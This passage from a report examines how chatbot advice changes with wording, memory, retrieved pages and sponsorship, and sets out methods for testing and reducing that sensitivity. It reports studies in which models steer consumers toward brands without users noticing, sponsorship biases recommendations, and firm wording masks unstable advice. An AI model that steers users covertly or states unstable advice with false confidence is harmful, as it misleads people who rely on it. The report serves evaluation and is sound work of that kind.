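| Laptop | 5.3 | 7.1 (not significant) | 61.3 | 74.3 (not significant) |

Participants also answered eight questions about the prompt and the reply, such as how clear they were, whether the prompt seemed biased towards a brand and whether anything stood out. Across the six categories this made 48 comparisons, and in 42 of them the two groups' answers were statistically equivalent. Participants rated the altered version worse in only one of the other six, where they found the prompt for games consoles less clear. They preferred the altered version in three, and the last two were inconclusive.

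Lin and colleagues conclude that people cannot distinguish the altered prompts from the ordinary ones. Their experiment shows only that two groups, each shown one version, rated them alike. Someone who saw both might well have spotted the changed words. But showing people one version is the more realistic test of everyday use, since a user who accepts a suggested prompt doesn't see the alternatives.

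The size of the effect doesn't carry over to ordinary rewording, because the researchers deliberately chose prompts that strongly favoured the target brand. The replies also came from Llama 3 and Gemma models that are now about two years old. The result is more useful as evidence that people may have no complaint about an exchange that has changed what they would buy. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), an earlier behavioural experiment, also found that conversational models could shift consumers' preferences.

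A missing option is even harder to notice, because users cannot ask why the model left out something they have not heard of. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) points out that a consumer may never consider a brand that the model omits, even if it would suit them.

### Feeling uninfluenced

People are also poor judges of how much advice has affected them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl studied this in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). They asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got arguments for both sides. They then gave each of 767 US participants one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Before answering, each participant read one of ChatGPT's arguments for or against the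 sacrifice.

The arguments moved people's judgements in the expected direction, even when the researchers told them the text came from a chatbot. Yet 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the argument. Many of them may have been right, because someone who already opposes the sacrifice will still oppose it after reading an argument against it.

But the judgements participants said they would have made on their own also leaned towards the argument they had read. The researchers assigned the arguments at random, so the two groups should have held similar views beforehand. At least some participants must have mistaken the chatbot's influence for their own opinion.

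The late-2022 version of ChatGPT is long out of date, so the experiment doesn't show how consistent current models are. Because the underestimate is a finding about people, there is less reason to expect it to disappear with newer models. However, the dilemmas were abstract and about strangers, and people may think harder about advice on their own health or savings.

### Confident wording and uncertain advice

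A user who gets only one answer has to judge its reliability mostly from the text, which may not show how close the decision was. A model that gives "go to hospital" a probability of 52.5% can write the same firm sentence as one that gives it 95%.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared people's estimates of how likely a model's answers were to be correct with the model's internal confidence, calculated from its probabilities. When people saw the models' default explanations, they tended to overestimate the accuracy of the answers, and they were worse than the models' own probabilities at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

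Steyvers and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o on questions with known answers. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the size of the gap may well be different today. A model's internal confidence in a fact is related to how stable its answer is under rewording, since a nearly tied decision is easier to reverse, but the two are not the same.

A more recent audit of shopping advice, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), found a similar mismatch between firm wording and unstable content. It evaluated 1,536 responses that ChatGPT, Google Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search gave to product questions. ChatGPT expressed a preference in the first person, as in the paper's title, in 79% of the responses that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's summaries. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a request. A shopper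 who asks once sees an apparently settled preference and no sign that the next reply might recommend a different product.

### Inputs that users may not see

Even two people who compare their answers may be unable to explain a difference. The blog post *an ai odyssey part 2 prompting peril* (2026) describes how a colleague and then the author asked ChatGPT essentially the same question, whether something was technically possible. ChatGPT told the colleague that it was not, but told the author that it was and explained how to do it. The author suggests that the wording, each person's custom instructions or their conversation histories might be responsible, and notes that users cannot easily control many of these factors. The difference may also have been due to chance, since each of them apparently asked only once.

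Besides the user's latest message, several hidden or half-hidden inputs can affect the reply:

- **Instructions.** The company that runs a service usually adds its own instructions, which users normally don't see. Users may also have written custom instructions months ago and forgotten them.
- **Memory and earlier conversations.** A chatbot may store facts about the user and add them to later prompts. Someone who once mentioned being anxious about their health may get different advice about a headache than a new user would, without knowing that the old remark played a part.
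- **Retrieved pages.** Many systems search the web before they answer. In the audit of shopping advice, ChatGPT and Gemini shared an average of only 5.4% of the website domains they displayed for the same question, and in 76.7% of comparisons they had none in common. Users can open the links, but they don't see which pages another search would have found.
- **Advertisements and sponsorship.** A label on the screen tells users that an advertisement exists, not whether the model received it as part of the prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short added request from the user removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored product was harmful. But a user who does not suspect sponsorship has little reason to make the request.
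- **The model and the surrounding software.** *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) notes that consumer products may add safety layers, account-level controls or routing, which sends different messages to different models. The name of a model may not settle which version answered, either. OpenAI's "chat-latest", which the researchers tested, is a label that the company can attach to a new model at any time.

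Some of these hidden inputs are useful. Memory can spare a patient from mentioning a penicillin allergy again, and a search can find a guideline missing from the model's training data. But users can't easily tell whether a hidden input has improved the advice or distorted it.

Researchers face a similar problem because a test through a programming interface may miss what an ordinary user would experience. In the shopping audit, the programming interfaces for ChatGPT and Gemini shared, on average, only 12.0% and 14.8% of domains with the corresponding consumer products.

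### Do people expect the same answer twice?

There is little direct evidence on why users do not notice. Survey researchers ask people whether they use chatbots, trust them or know what they do, but seldom whether they expect two people with the same question to get the same advice. Studies of how people imagine chatbots work provide only indirect evidence.

*How do people think AI works?* (2026) discusses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults, in which 86% correctly said that chatbots write text and answer questions. Considerably fewer understood how chatbots do this. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), a study of ChatGPT users, describes three common ideas of how it produces a reply. Some participants saw the process as a kind of magic, and others imagined a very capable search engine. The third idea, that the model generates each word partly at random, is closest to the truth, but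 only participants with a technical background held it.

Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine may assume that the right answer is stored somewhere and that any sensible wording will find it. This inference is plausible, but the study did not test it. Some people expect wording to matter. One participant in *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024) expected a chatbot's answer to be correct as long as they used the right terms. Such a user might rephrase a question after a poor answer, but they would first have to recognise it as poor, and they might then blame themselves for it.

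### Users who do catch problems

Some users recognise bad answers. The blogger who wrote about the contradictory ChatGPT answers reports receiving generic replies that were clearly not quite right. In the Oxford study, some participants who had left out information added it later in the conversation, which gave the model a chance to correct its advice. In both cases, users have to know or suspect that something is missing, and people often ask for advice because they don't know what matters.

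People can also react to an inconsistency without knowing the right answer. In an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered questions on unfamiliar topics with the help of an AI assistant. They gave the same answer as the assistant about 75% of the time overall, but only 62% when its responses were inconsistent. Whether the assistant was right had no statistically significant effect on how often they followed it, although the result was close to the threshold for significance.

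People who could not reliably tell a wrong answer from a right one still became more cautious when the responses were inconsistent. This is the best evidence that users overlook inconsistency largely because they don't see it, rather than because they don't care about it. It is also one reason some researchers have tried showing people several responses at once, as in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability* (2025). Even so, participants in the companion experiment followed most of the inconsistent advice.

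Most people do not trust chatbots blindly. In a June 2024 poll by KFF, a US health policy research organisation, 56% of adults, and half of those who used AI, said they were not confident they could tell true from false information in chatbot responses. BetaNews' *Americans increasingly verify AI chatbot answers using Google or other sources* describes a survey in which many users said they double-checked answers elsewhere. The survey came from ChatOn, which sells a chatbot app, and people may overstate how careful they are.

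Users who double-check advice can catch a false statement or a dangerous recommendation, but they are much less likely to discover that a small change in the input would have produced different advice. For example, a patient who looks up the advertised drug may find that it is a standard treatment for the condition and correctly conclude that the advice was sound.

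## How should an advisory system be tested?

Users cannot see how a different message would have changed their advice, but a tester can submit many versions of one message and compare the recommendations. The comparison can mislead because replies vary even when the input stays the same, a rewrite can accidentally change the facts, and crude scoring can make two equivalent replies look like different advice. The tester should also settle the definitions before reading any replies, because it is easy to choose ones afterwards that produce the expected result.

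### Define the recommendation and the material change

Each reply needs a label for the action it recommends. For a triage chatbot, the labels could be the Oxford study's five levels of care, which range from self-care to an ambulance. Free-text replies can be awkward to label, since a model may advise rest but also tell the user to go to hospital if the pain gets worse.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses similar labels for ProtectionBench, a set of 285 short scenarios. In each one, the model has to choose whether to attend first to a person or animal at little risk or to an object at greater risk, for example a dog standing in five centimetres of water or an e-book reader that has just fallen into it. The researchers label each reply by the first action it commits to in the situation described. Caveats about other situations do not change the label,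 and a reply that refuses or contradicts itself is labelled "unknown". An advice test could use the same rule, with an extra label for replies that ask a question first, as GPT-4o should have done with the "terrible headache" message.

The tester also has to decide which changes in the advice matter. On a five-level triage scale, any change of level could count, but the test results should show its direction and size, because a move from ambulance to self-care is far worse than a move from a routine appointment to a same-day one. Investment advice has no natural levels, so the tester has to choose a threshold, such as a change of ten percentage points in the allocation to shares. The threshold should depend on how the difference would affect the user.

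The same advice can be harmless for one user and dangerous for another. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues) gives the example of someone who asks how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to eat somewhat less suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but not a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia. Each test case should therefore come with a short profile of the user, which may include details the user's message leaves out.

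### Collect realistic messages

Kempermann and colleagues drew their questions from 1,452 Reddit posts about health and 1,248 about personal finance. They used models to pick out the requests for advice and GPT-4o to turn these into general questions, and two researchers then selected the final set. This method produces realistic topics but tidy wording. A test of input sensitivity should keep people's own wording, with their permission and without identifying details, because it needs to measure how typing errors, omissions and stray remarks affect the advice.

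Some of the messages should be incomplete, because a tester cannot assume that users will supply everything the advice depends on. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added the personal details that users said they would disclose, and separately those that professionals considered important for safety. With either addition, the advice was still less safe for vulnerable users than it had looked to a scorer who knew nothing about them.

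Advice flips more easily in close cases, so the flip rate depends on what share of the cases are close. If a perturbation changes the advice in 30% of close cases and in no clear ones, the flip rate is 1.5% for a sample of everyday messages in which 5% are close, and 15% for a test set in which half are close. Both figures are useful, but only the first estimates how often ordinary users would be affected. A tester who wants both should use a random sample of real messages and a set of difficult cases, and report the two results separately.

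### Build families of perturbations

A family is a group of perturbations of the same type. The table gives an example of each family. The recommended action should stay the same under every perturbation.

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Spelling and format | "diabetees" for "diabetes", "five mg" for "5 mg" |
| Tone | "It hurts" becomes "Honestly, it hurts!!" |
| Identity | "I am a man" becomes "I am a woman", where sex has no bearing on the case |
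| Order | The user mentions the medication before the symptoms, not after them |
| Framing | "Should I go to hospital?" becomes "Can I stay at home?" |
| Irrelevant detail | The user adds that they study history |
| Hidden context | The chatbot's memory contains a note that the user likes short replies |

The spelling and format examples come from *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026). For the framing test, the tester compares the recommended actions, not the "yes" or "no". Testing hidden context requires access to the product's full prompt. An outside tester without that access can partly compensate by using accounts with different histories.

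Each version of the input should change only one thing, so that the tester knows what caused any difference in the advice. Simple programs can change spelling and format without touching the rest of the text. Changes of tone usually require a person or a model. Because a model may also alter other things, the tester should compare the advice given for its emotional rewrite with the advice given for a neutral rewrite by the same model.

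A test should include several types of rewording for each message, because some types change the results much more than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared an instruction for classifying text with four rewordings of it. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by only 3.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, so a tester who tried only synonyms would have concluded that the wording hardly mattered. But turning verbs into nouns changed the results by 16.5 points, and the version with restructured clauses differed from the other versions by 8.4 to 28.1 points.

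### Add directional tests

A chatbot that tells everyone to go to A&E would pass every test in the table, so the tester also needs directional tests. Adding "it started suddenly" to a headache message should make the advice more urgent, and adding that a hospital scan this morning found nothing wrong should usually make it less urgent. Both kinds of test are needed because a system that became more cautious whenever a message got longer would pass any test that only checked for more urgency.

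ProtectionBench has a good example of a directional test. In one scenario, a healthy cat jumps from a table towards a thick carpet while a porcelain cup falls from the same height towards a tiled floor. In the reversed version, the cat falls from a high balcony towards a stone courtyard and the cup falls towards a padded box. The text is similar, but the greater danger has moved from the cup to the cat. Across ten reversed scenarios, the nine models chose the side in greater danger in 85% to 100% of responses.

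Another control replaced the cat with a rubber ball. Models then mostly saved the cup, so a general inability to compare risks probably does not explain why they often chose the cat in the original scenario. Similarly, if a chatbot gives bad advice to an anxious user, the tester can remove the anxiety from the prompt and keep the symptoms to check whether the chatbot can assess the medical problem at all.

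A perfect score on ten scenarios, each run four times, is weak evidence about rare errors. If the 40 responses were independent, a model with a true error rate of 7% would still get all of them right about one time in twenty. Li, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these small sets cannot measure rare errors precisely.

### Check that the versions are equivalent

If a rewrite changes the facts, different advice may be correct. To guard against this, Li, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite each of the 285 ProtectionBench prompts once. It had to keep the setting, the numbers, the physical states and the order of the two options, and it was not allowed to add hazards or moral rules. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then independently compared each rewrite with the original. They judged whether

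- the meaning was the same,
- the constraints of the task were intact,
- the English was natural, and
- the wording had changed substantially.

The researchers kept a rewrite only if both judges said it met all four criteria, which left 262 of the 285. They read 50 of the rewrites themselves and found no change of meaning.

The last criterion is easy to forget, but a rewrite that barely differs from the original makes the system look stable without testing much. The researchers also didn't repair rejected rewrites or use the tested models' answers to decide which rewrites to keep. Discarding rewrites because they changed the advice would remove the failures the test is meant to find.

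Automatic checks can miss clinically important changes. Alkaeed describes a method that replaces medical terms with their closest synonyms and gives "stethoscope" as a replacement for "auscultation", although auscultation is the act of listening to the body and a stethoscope is the instrument used for it. In another example, which Alkaeed labels as preserving the meaning, "recommends starting insulin therapy immediately" becomes "Immediately, the physician recommends initiating insulin therapy". In the original, the treatment must start at once, but the rewrite could mean only that the recommendation came quickly. A clinician should therefore review at least a random sample of medical rewrites and every rewrite that appears to change the advice. To keep the review fair, the clinician should not know which rewrites appeared to change the advice.

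### Repeat every input

Suppose a chatbot advises urgent care with probability *p* = 0.9 for one wording and *q* = 0.6 for another. If a tester submits each wording once, the two recommendations differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.

Much of this would happen without any change of wording. Two replies to the first wording disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and two replies to the second with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The average is 0.33. Changing the wording therefore adds only 0.09 to the disagreement, which is the square of the gap between *p* and *q*:

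[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)².

The squared figure understates the problem. Of every 100 people, 90 would be told to seek urgent care if they used the first wording, but only 60 if they used the second. The report should therefore give the 30-point gap as well as the excess disagreement.

To detect this gap, the tester needs about 30 runs of each wording. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power), the usual approximation is

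n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)² = 7.84 × 0.33 / 0.09 ≈ 29.

A slightly different version of the formula gives 32, and Fisher's exact test, which is stricter, needs closer to 40. Smaller gaps require far more runs. Detecting a difference between 0.9 and 0.75 takes about 100 runs of each wording.

Testers often compromise on three runs per wording, but this can mislead them. If a chatbot advises urgent care 90% of the time for one wording and 60% for the other, the majority of three replies is the same for both wordings 64% of the time, so the tester would usually see no problem. The majorities differ in the other 36% of cases, but they would also differ 26% of the time for a chatbot that advises urgent care 75% of the time for both wordings. Even the most extreme result, three urgent replies to one wording and none to the other, has a p-value of 0.10 in Fisher's exact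 test, which is not significant at the 5% level.

Fewer runs are enough if the tester only wants to know how sensitive the system is on average. Suppose the tester submits each wording of a case twice, and records urgent advice as 1 and anything else as 0. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> be the results for one wording, and *Y*<sub>1</sub> and *Y*<sub>2</sub> the results for the other. The average value of

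(X<sub>1</sub> − Y<sub>1</sub>)(X<sub>2</sub> − Y<sub>2</sub>)

is (p − q)², because the runs are independent. A single case tells the tester almost nothing, but across 500 cases like the one above, the estimate of 0.09 would have a standard error of about 0.02. This method shows how large the problem is overall but not which cases are affected.

Testing 100 cases in nine versions with 30 runs each takes 27,000 replies. The tester can use fewer replies by first screening every version of each case with four runs, which takes 3,600 replies, and then running the suspicious pairs another 30 times. The final analysis should use only the new runs, because the tester chose those pairs for their unusual results in the first round. All runs should use the product's normal temperature. Setting it to zero reduces the number of runs needed but hides variation that users would experience.

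### Score the replies

A scoring program that looks for an exact phrase or letter can mistake reworded advice for different advice. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such rigid scoring accounts for much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, with the instructions worded 12 ways. They scored the answers both with conventional automatic methods and by having another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare each one with the correct answer.

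On one set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 instructions when a program compared the probabilities of the answer options, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation was only 0.5 points when the AI judge read the model's written answers. On mathematics problems, however, careful rules that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the AI judge's, so the problem is crude rules rather than rule-based scoring in general.

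This is convincing evidence that some reported sensitivity comes from scoring, but it doesn't show that advice is stable. People also checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. Only 73% of the questions had answers that were all correct or all incorrect across the 12 versions, so individual answers changed even though the averages were stable.

The remaining 27% shouldn't be read as a flip rate either, because with 12 versions, an independent 2.6% chance of an unusual result per answer would produce it. The instructions also varied only in how they asked for an answer, whereas many perturbations of advice change the facts, the tone or the description of the user.

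AI judges are also sensitive to small changes in their instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five models as judges of dialogue, summaries and answers to questions, each with five wordings of the judging instructions. Agreement was almost perfect when the judges received identical instructions five times, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89, but fell sharply when the wording changed. The paper gives an overall kappa of 0.24 for the changed wordings, while its table of results by type of judgement averages 0.40.

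Some of the rewordings may have changed the task. One version of the instructions used "understandable" where another used "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a higher standard. Human annotators rated the pairs of instructions 76 out of 100 for equivalence on average. But ten people who rated replies using the same instructions agreed with a kappa of 0.80, so changes in meaning probably explain only part of the models' disagreement.

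The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. Hua and colleagues checked their results with a second judge model and got almost the same averages, but they did not reword the judging instructions. Their judge also only had to decide whether an answer matched the correct one, while the judges in *Prompt Lottery* mostly rated qualities such as helpfulness or clarity on a scale. Agreement was higher for more factual tasks, averaging 0.69 for whether an answer followed from the evidence, but it averaged only 0.47 for rating correctness from 1 to 5. On one such correctness task, rewording the instructions changed the ranking of the tested models in 43% of comparisons. A company that compares two chatbots using a single judge prompt could therefore pick the wrong one.

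Labelling the recommended action should be easier than rating quality. In ProtectionBench, two judge models gave the same label to 99.3% of replies from models accessed through an API, but to only 84.1% of replies from Qwen3.5 models, so a judge that works well for one system may work less well for another. The researchers sent the disagreements to a third model and, in a few cases, to a person. A manual check of 100 final labels found no errors.

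Random judge errors can make a chatbot look less sensitive than it is. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of replies at random, whatever the wording of the user's message. The chatbot's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 would appear as 0.82 and 0.58, and the excess disagreement would fall from 0.09 to about 0.06. Errors that depend on the user's wording can create false signs of sensitivity, for example if a judge rates the same reply as less serious when the user's message is full of typos.

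For this reason, a judge that labels the action should see the reply but not the user's message, unless the reply makes no sense without it. A judge that rates how dangerous the advice is also needs information about the user, because it cannot recognise that diet advice is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder if it doesn't know about the disorder. Kempermann and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 rate the safety of replies from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a seven-point scale. For highly vulnerable users, the rating dropped from about 5 to about 3 when the judge could see the user's profile. The researchers did not formally validate these ratings against experts' judgements, and a profile full of problems may itself make a judge more pessimistic.

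Using several wordings of the judging instructions also helps. In three datasets, Subasic and colleagues found that the average score from five wordings had a correlation of 0.54 or 0.55 with human ratings, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for the standard wording alone. They did not test whether repeating the standard wording five times would have worked as well.

### Choose which figures to report

No single figure describes input sensitivity well. The table gives several for the chatbot that advises urgent care with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, assuming that urgent care is the right advice.

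| Figure | Value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, one run of each wording | 42% | Includes run-to-run variation |
| Flip rate, most likely recommendation | 0% | Misses changes that don't reverse the majority |
| Excess disagreement | 0.09 | Makes large gaps look small |
| Spread between highest and lowest probability | 30 points | Tends to grow with the number of wordings |
| Worst case, the lowest probability of the right advice | 60% | Picks out unlucky results |
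| Errica's sensitivity | 0.81 | Includes run-to-run variation |

If a report gave only the flip rate of the most likely recommendation, this chatbot would look perfectly stable. The report should still include that rate, because a reversal of the usual advice is especially serious, but it should give the spread beside it.

The last row comes from Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, who define sensitivity as

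S = −Σ<sub>r</sub> p̄(r) ln p̄(r) / ln C.

Here *p̄(r)* is the probability of recommendation *r*, averaged over the wordings, and *C* is the number of possible recommendations. The measure is 0 if the system always gives the same recommendation and 1 if it gives all of them equally often. Like an invariance test, the measure doesn't require knowing the right answer.

For the chatbot in the example, the average probability of urgent care is 0.75, which gives a sensitivity of 0.81. But a chatbot that advises urgent care 75% of the time for both wordings would get the same score, even though the wording has no effect on its advice. Errica and colleagues largely avoided this problem by setting the temperature to zero. At a normal temperature, the tester can subtract the average of the scores for the individual wordings from this score. The result is 0.81 − 0.72 = 0.09 for the chatbot in the example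 and zero for the second chatbot.

Errica and colleagues also define consistency, which compares two cases that belong in the same category, such as two emergencies:

1 − ½ Σ<sub>r</sub> |p̄(r) − p̄′(r)|.

If a chatbot advises urgent care for 75% of the wordings of a haemorrhage case and 95% of the wordings of a stroke case, its consistency across the two cases is 0.8. Low consistency means the system treats similar cases differently, which may point to a particular weakness. High consistency isn't necessarily good, since a system that gives everyone the same wrong advice scores 1.

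Sensitivity scores help testers find problem cases. In a test with 30 wordings, Errica and colleagues ranked questions by sensitivity and found that the top ten were all about dates, which the model had not categorized consistently. A tester could similarly find that the most unstable medical cases all involve children, without first determining the right advice for each case.

The worst case matters because some users will use the worst wording. However, the lowest result is partly due to chance. If a chatbot advises urgent care 75% of the time for each of 20 wordings, and the tester runs each wording 30 times, the lowest observed rate will typically be about 60%. The tester should therefore run the worst wording again and report the new result.

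ProtectionBench measures another kind of worst case, the share of prompts for which a model chose the low-risk person or animal at least once in four runs. This share was 34.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol with no extra reasoning and 35.8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Sol made that choice in 31.1% of all responses and DeepSeek in only 14.1%. Sol chose this way on nearly the same prompts each time, so asking again would rarely have changed its answer, whereas DeepSeek's choices varied more between runs. A test report should therefore give both the average rate and the worst case.

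Subgroup differences need separate figures. One shows how the advice changes when only the stated identity changes. Another compares how strongly typing errors or tone affect the advice given to different groups, such as women and men. Detecting a 30-point difference between the effect for women and the effect for men takes about four times as many replies as detecting a single 30-point effect.

### Correct for many comparisons

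A test with many perturbations will probably produce some false alarms. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and the system is perfectly stable, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each p-value must be below 0.0025. In the worked case, this raises the number of runs needed per wording from about 30 to about 60.

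Holm's method is less strict than the Bonferroni correction but gives the same protection against false alarms. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. The tester stops at the first failure. Suppose five perturbations have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three results are significant. With the Bonferroni correction, only the first would be significant.

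Results from similar cases are also not independent. The 285 ProtectionBench prompts are variations on only 34 basic scenarios, with different animals or people, and a model is likely to react similarly to a Labrador and a spaniel in the rain. The researchers therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole scenarios. The table shows how often the models chose the low-risk person or animal in the original prompts and in the 262 accepted rewrites.

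| Model | Original (%) | Rewrite (%) | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.69 | 11.74 | −2.96 | −6.30 to +0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.37 | 19.47 | +2.10 | −4.82 to +9.06 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.70 | 15.65 | −1.05 | −5.64 to +3.78 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.63 | 73.00 | −5.63 | −22.27 to +9.78 |

All four intervals include zero, so the researchers detected no reliable shift. If they had treated Jev's 1,048 responses to each version as independent, the margin of error would have been about ±3.7 points instead of about ±16, and the 5.6-point drop would have looked significant.

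A non-significant result does not prove that a system is stable. Jev's interval, for example, includes a fall of 22 points. To claim stability, a tester should decide beforehand how large a shift would be acceptable and show that the whole interval lies within that limit. DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi would pass with a limit of 10 points in either direction, but none of the four models would pass with a limit of 5.

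The check also measures only the average shift, so opposite changes in different scenarios would cancel out. The researchers used several judges to score the free-text replies to the originals but only GPT-5.6 Terra to score those to the rewrites, so a difference between judges could have created or hidden a small shift.

### Compare the system with people

People also react to wording, so a system whose advice changes with the wording may be no worse than a human adviser. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested this by giving people and five open models the same set of differently worded instructions for rating how offensive a text was and identifying the emotion in it. For each combination of text and instruction, they collected answers from ten people and 100 answers from each model.

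The researchers measured how far each change to the instructions moved the distribution of answers, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. Most of the human figure is probably noise, because two groups of ten people will give somewhat different answers even to identical instructions. Changing only a conjunction, such as "or", moved people's answers by 0.31 in one task and 0.32 in the other, about the same as the average for all changes. The higher human average therefore does not show that people are more sensitive to wording.

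The variation between instructions is more informative. The standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so the models' answers depended much more on which change the researchers had made. But some changes affected people too. Of 18 statistical tests on the human answers, eight were significant at the 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance. New answer labels had the strongest effects. Reversing the order of the labels in the offensiveness task and adding typing errors to the labels in the emotion task also had significant effects. Testers therefore need to check whether a change affects people rather than rely on intuition.

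An advisory system should be compared with people who give the same kind of advice, such as triage nurses or financial advisers. Each person should see only one version of a case, because someone who remembers the original will try to be consistent. Two separate groups should see the original, because the disagreement between them shows how much people differ when nothing changes, just as repeated runs do for a model. Li, Papay and Klinger spent £2,400 on their human study, but professional advisers would cost considerably more per answer.

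Disagreement among people can also show which cases are open to dispute. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models' answers across 64 versions of a prompt and found that the answers generally varied more for texts on which human coders disagreed, although the strength and direction of this pattern differed between models. A tester should report the flip rate separately for cases on which the experts agree, because changing advice is harder to justify in those cases.

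People's answers are not always the right standard. If nurses take a woman's pain less seriously than a man's, a chatbot that does the same matches the human baseline but is still unfair. But the baseline does show whether replacing a human adviser with the system would reduce or worsen this problem.

### Retest after every update

A test result applies only to the version and settings the tester used. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the low-risk person or animal at least once in 34.7% of the ProtectionBench prompts when it used no extra reasoning, but in 7.7% when it used maximum reasoning. A company that lowers the reasoning setting to save money could therefore change the advice considerably without changing the model.

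Changing a service's standing instructions can also affect its sensitivity, but the effect may not carry over to another model. In one of Errica and colleagues' tests, adding a description of each category to the instructions lowered Mixtral's sensitivity from 0.203 to 0.013. The same addition lowered Llama 3's sensitivity, which was already low, from 0.018 to 0.016. A company that switches models cannot assume that its tested instructions will work equally well with the new one.

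The tester should keep the complete prompts, the replies, the settings and the exact version of the advisory model. If the model that scores the replies has changed since the last test, the tester should have the new one rescore the old replies, or a change in scoring could look like a change in advice. If the old version of the advisory model is still available, the tester should ideally run both versions during the same period.

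Testers should keep some cases the same so that results are comparable over time, and add new ones because developers may adjust the system until it passes the familiar cases. If the flip rate falls for the old cases but not for the new ones, the developers have probably fitted the system to the old cases without making it more stable in general.

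## Can the sensitivity be reduced?

Developers can make advice less sensitive to wording by controlling what reaches the model, combining several of its answers, or training it to treat equivalent messages alike. Most experiments on these methods used multiple-choice questions or yes-or-no decisions, not real requests for advice, so it is uncertain how much the methods would help in a product that gives advice. Each method can also make the system ignore information it should have used.

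### Collect the same facts from everyone

A form that asks every headache patient how quickly the pain came on would probably have revealed that it came on suddenly, a detail missing from one of the Oxford messages. A system can also ask such questions in conversation. But a form's questions don't depend on how the user writes, whereas a model that chooses its own questions may ask fewer of someone who sounds calm.

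Structured questions mainly fix omissions. In the financial study, adding the missing figures to people's messages removed some faults in the advice and left others almost unchanged. The user's tone can still affect the advice unless the model sees only the answers to the questions, but then it misses anything the questions don't cover.

Letting a model conduct the interview can introduce other errors. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) compared ten interviews by a language model with six by clinicians. The model tended to ask two things at once, which can make a plain "yes" hard to interpret. Both the model and the clinicians sometimes recorded answers on topics nobody had raised, and the model did so 2.5 times as often per session. All of these answers were that the patient did not have the characteristic in question, and 95% of the model's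 were correct.

If 5% of patients have a symptom, a system can reach that 95% by writing "no" for every patient without asking, but it will miss everyone who has the symptom. An intake record therefore needs a separate entry for "not asked".

### Rewrite the message before advising

A system can also turn the user's message into a neutral summary and base the advice on that. "My neck is stif" and "Honestly, my neck is so stiff!!" would both become "neck stiffness".

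Telling the model to ignore irrelevant details is simpler but works poorly. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested this on 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. The researchers varied the person's race and gender and compared each answer with the model's answer to a version that mentioned neither. The table shows the average distance between the two answers in log-odds, where zero means the details had no effect.

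| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Decide from a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

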